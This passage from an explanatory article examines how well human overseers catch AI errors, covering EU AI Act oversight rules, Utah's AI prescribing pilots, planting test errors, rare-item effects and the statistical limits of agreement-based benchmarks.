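Some of the Google DeepMind researchers have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant to combine people and AI so that they judge better together. Shi and colleagues, who include some of its staff, suggest having the AI produce evidence, tests and small steps that a person can verify, even when the person couldn't have found the answer. They also want to test whether people catch more errors if they give their own judgement before seeing the AI's. No one has yet shown that either method helps people catch errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

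## What would oversight look like if it were tested as a team?

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. As adopted in 2024, it requires the system's provider to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The overseers must be able to:

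- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, or require anyone to measure the share they do catch. A provider could arguably comply with a clear display, a manual that warns about automation bias and a working stop button, even if overseers missed nine errors out of ten.

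Article 14 could be read more strictly, because it says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". Article 9 also requires providers to test whether high-risk systems comply with requirements that include those in Article 14, using metrics chosen in advance. A regulator could therefore argue that providers must test the system with overseers. But Article 9 leaves the choice of metrics largely to the provider, who may choose ones that don't involve overseers.

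Official guidance on oversight could settle the question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26. It sets no deadline for them, but separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law are due by 1 August 2027.

The same amendment postponed the oversight duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a company could buy a hiring system in November 2027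 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

### Can an overseer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people mostly can't. Requiring oversight still reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker assigned to oversee the algorithm gets the blame. Green proposes that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

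The experiments on error detection support only a weaker version of Green's first step, because people do catch some errors, though often fewer than half. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected without such rules.

A dispute in Utah shows the kind of reasoning that worries Green. The state lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, and in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging it to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, reasoning in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was reviewing every refill. The response gives no figure for how many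 wrong refills the physicians catch, but it does list safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer, such as a ban on controlled substances and on new prescriptions.

Keeping a person in charge can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the average decision more accurate. Someone refused a loan may want a human who can hear their objection and change the outcome. A person with authority can also stop a system that suddenly fails, even if they miss most individual errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 cases a day and notices only 40% of errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer has about an 8% chance of noticing at least one error on a given day. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 30%, that chance rises to about 92%.

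The argument from accountability is weaker if the person can't realistically influence the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's AI pilots goes out under the licence of a supervising physician. A patient can therefore hold the physician responsible, but once the physician checks only a sample of prescriptions, they may never have seen that patient's.

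### Planting errors

An organisation can find out how well its overseers catch errors by planting some. Airports do this with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could similarly mix cases with wrong AI answers into its doctors' ordinary work.

The planted errors should resemble those the AI actually makes. The best ones are past mistakes that were later discovered, because invented errors may be easier to spot. But a collection of past mistakes leaves out the ones nobody discovered, which are probably the hardest to catch, so the test may still overstate how well the reviewers catch errors. The reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors but not which cases contain them, and the software has to withdraw each planted case before it affects a patient.

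The hospital would then measure the share of errors caught, the share of right answers overturned and the time per case. It can combine them into one figure:

harm = missed errors × cost of each + wrong overrides × cost of each + review time × cost of time

Comparing this figure with the harm the AI does when nobody reviews it gives a version of synergy that weights errors by the damage they do. If the law forbids unreviewed use, the hospital can instead compare two oversight arrangements. Some reviewers should also judge the planted cases without seeing the AI's answer, to show whether the answer leads people to miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

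Reviewers may also get worse during a shift. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand missed more of them after the first half hour. A hospital can check for a similar decline by spreading planted errors evenly over the shift. It would need about 170 planted errors in each of the first and last hours to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 60% to 45%, so it would have to pool results from many reviewers and shifts.

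### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The test also needs a realistic error rate, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty response, so its size depends on the task.

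Boredom is one possible reason, but even a perfectly attentive reviewer should catch a smaller share of rare errors. Suppose each AI answer gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. It averages 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, and in both cases varies with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer overrides the AI when suspicion exceeds a threshold. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override and the AI's error rate is e, the threshold that minimises total harm is

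threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − e) / 10e)

| AI's error rate | Best threshold | Errors caught | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows. When errors are rare, most answers that look suspicious are right, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before overriding one. In the experiments on law and medicine, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If it had been wrong once in a hundred cases, the same people might have caught a much smaller share of its errors.

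Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. At a rate of 1%, a hospital needs 10,000 cases to plant 100 errors, and even then its estimate of the share caught has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Planting also makes reviewers more alert than usual, because if the AI's own error rate is 0.1%, planting errors in another 1% of cases makes errors about eleven times as common. The result will therefore be too optimistic for everyday work unless the hospital keeps planting errors after the test, which should maintain the extra alertness.

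A test that uses only the AI's usual mistakes can't show how people cope when conditions change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US advisory body, called for ways to test human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do. It described early research that disrupts a simulated task and measures how the people and machines respond. A hospital could similarly test its team with a faulty camera or a type of patient new to the system. The report also describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Oversight tests are therefore best run where the reviewers work.

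### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The company describes it as the first in the United States to issue initial prescriptions rather than renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

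Oversight has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterward, every day. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The number of cases limits how low an error rate a test can establish. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If no serious errors occur in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 cases, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

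Both bounds assume that the physician would notice every serious error. If the physician notices only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × d):

| Share of errors the physician notices | Bound after 100 clean cases | Bound after 500 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 44% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 15% | 3.0% |

The middle row uses the detection rate of the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos, but doctors checking acne prescriptions could do much better or worse. If a physician notices a fifth of the errors, finding none in 500 cases is no more reassuring than finding none in 100 would be for one who notices every error.

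Even a very careful physician may be unable to detect some errors at review. If the physician has only the photographs and answers that were given to the AI, the physician cannot know about an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. Someone has to follow up with the patients to find such errors.

The bounds also apply only to the average patient. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and the AI makes no serious errors with them, its serious error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. Utah has already dealt with a similar problem in the Doctronic pilot. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medications. If a reviewer who misses nothing finds no errors in those 250, the error rate for that group is at most about 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group could have moved to lighter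 review after a handful of cases.

The stakes in the acne pilot are fairly low, and a 3% error rate may be tolerable if the typical error is an ineffective cream. But the weekly samples will be a weak check on anything more serious. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and 0.6% contain a serious error. A physician who samples 20 a week and notices 44% of the errors in them would find one about every 19 weeks. In that time, more than 110 patients would receive a prescription with a serious error.

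### A benchmark that rewards careless reviewers

In Utah's pilots, a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work before oversight is loosened. Companies file monthly reports, and the state verifies key figures. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases.

But the rate of agreement depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. With e again for the AI's error rate, d for the share of errors corrected and f for the share of right answers overturned,

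agreement = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

A reviewer who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time, however often the AI is wrong. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 20% of its errors and overturns 1% of its right answers, the two agree on 97.1% of answers. If another AI is wrong only 3% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 90% of its errors and overturns 3% of its right answers, they agree on 94.4%. If the benchmark for lighter oversight were 96% agreement, only the less accurate AI would qualify.

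The state's follow-up of problems has a similar weakness. In the Doctronic pilot, cases where the AI and the physician disagree get a further review and a risk rating. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents range from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about the errors that physicians noticed, but an error that both the AI and the physician missed would not be counted.

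Planting errors would help here and take little extra work. Suppose Nolla Health mixed 30 fictitious patients with wrong prescriptions into the review of the first 500, and the physician caught 27. The detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. If the physician found no serious errors among the real patients, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.8% even at the bottom of that range, close to the 0.6% limit for a reviewer who caught every error. The measured detection rate would probably be somewhat optimistic, because errors would be more common than in normal work.

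### Which designs help people catch errors?

Feedback is a promising way to improve oversight, but the evidence for it concerns average accuracy. Only three of the ten feedback studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time, and average synergy can't show whether people became better at catching errors. Real work also provides poor feedback, since a physician may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a treatment failed. Reviewers can get immediate feedback on planted errors. But feedback on every case might make detection worse when the AI is right 99% of the time, because 99 of every 100 cases would give the reviewer a reason to trust it.

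There is slightly more direct evidence for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about meal ingredients, one of which was to have them decide first. When results from the three designs were pooled, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were shown the advice and an explanation straight away. However, choosing ingredients is very different from clinical work, and the pooled result doesn't show how much deciding first contributed.

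Judging each case before seeing the AI's answer also removes most of the time saved by using AI, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. An organisation could keep most of that saving by hiding the AI's answer in only a random tenth of cases. If physicians agreed with the AI in 85% of those cases and 97% of the others, seeing its answer would account for about 12 points of agreement. Some of that increase might come from good advice that changed their minds, and planting errors in the AI's answers would help to show how much.

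The most informative evidence on detection comes from dividing the work by the AI's confidence, and the results are mixed. In the Google DeepMind study, sending people only the AI's least confident ratings raised overall accuracy. Reviewers also saw errors more often, which should make errors easier to notice. But fewer than half of the AI's errors reached a reviewer, and reviewers missed some of those, so even with the best form of help they caught only about 30% of the total. Adding a random sample of the confident ratings wouldn't catch many more errors, but it would show how many of those ratings were wrong.

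There is no direct evidence that choosing reviewers by their collaborative ability helps catch errors, and doing so could backfire. The existing measure counts right answers reached with an AI, so people who accept whatever a good AI tells them can score well. The critical reviewer from the earlier 1,000-case example would score slightly lower than someone who accepted everything, and so would not be selected.

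An employer could instead score candidates on how many planted errors they catch, and count wrong overrides separately so that people can't do well by rejecting everything. If each candidate saw 20 planted errors, someone who typically catches 60% would outscore someone who typically catches 40% about nine times out of ten. The scores would be useful only if the same people keep catching more errors after months on the job and with a newer model, which nobody appears to have tested.
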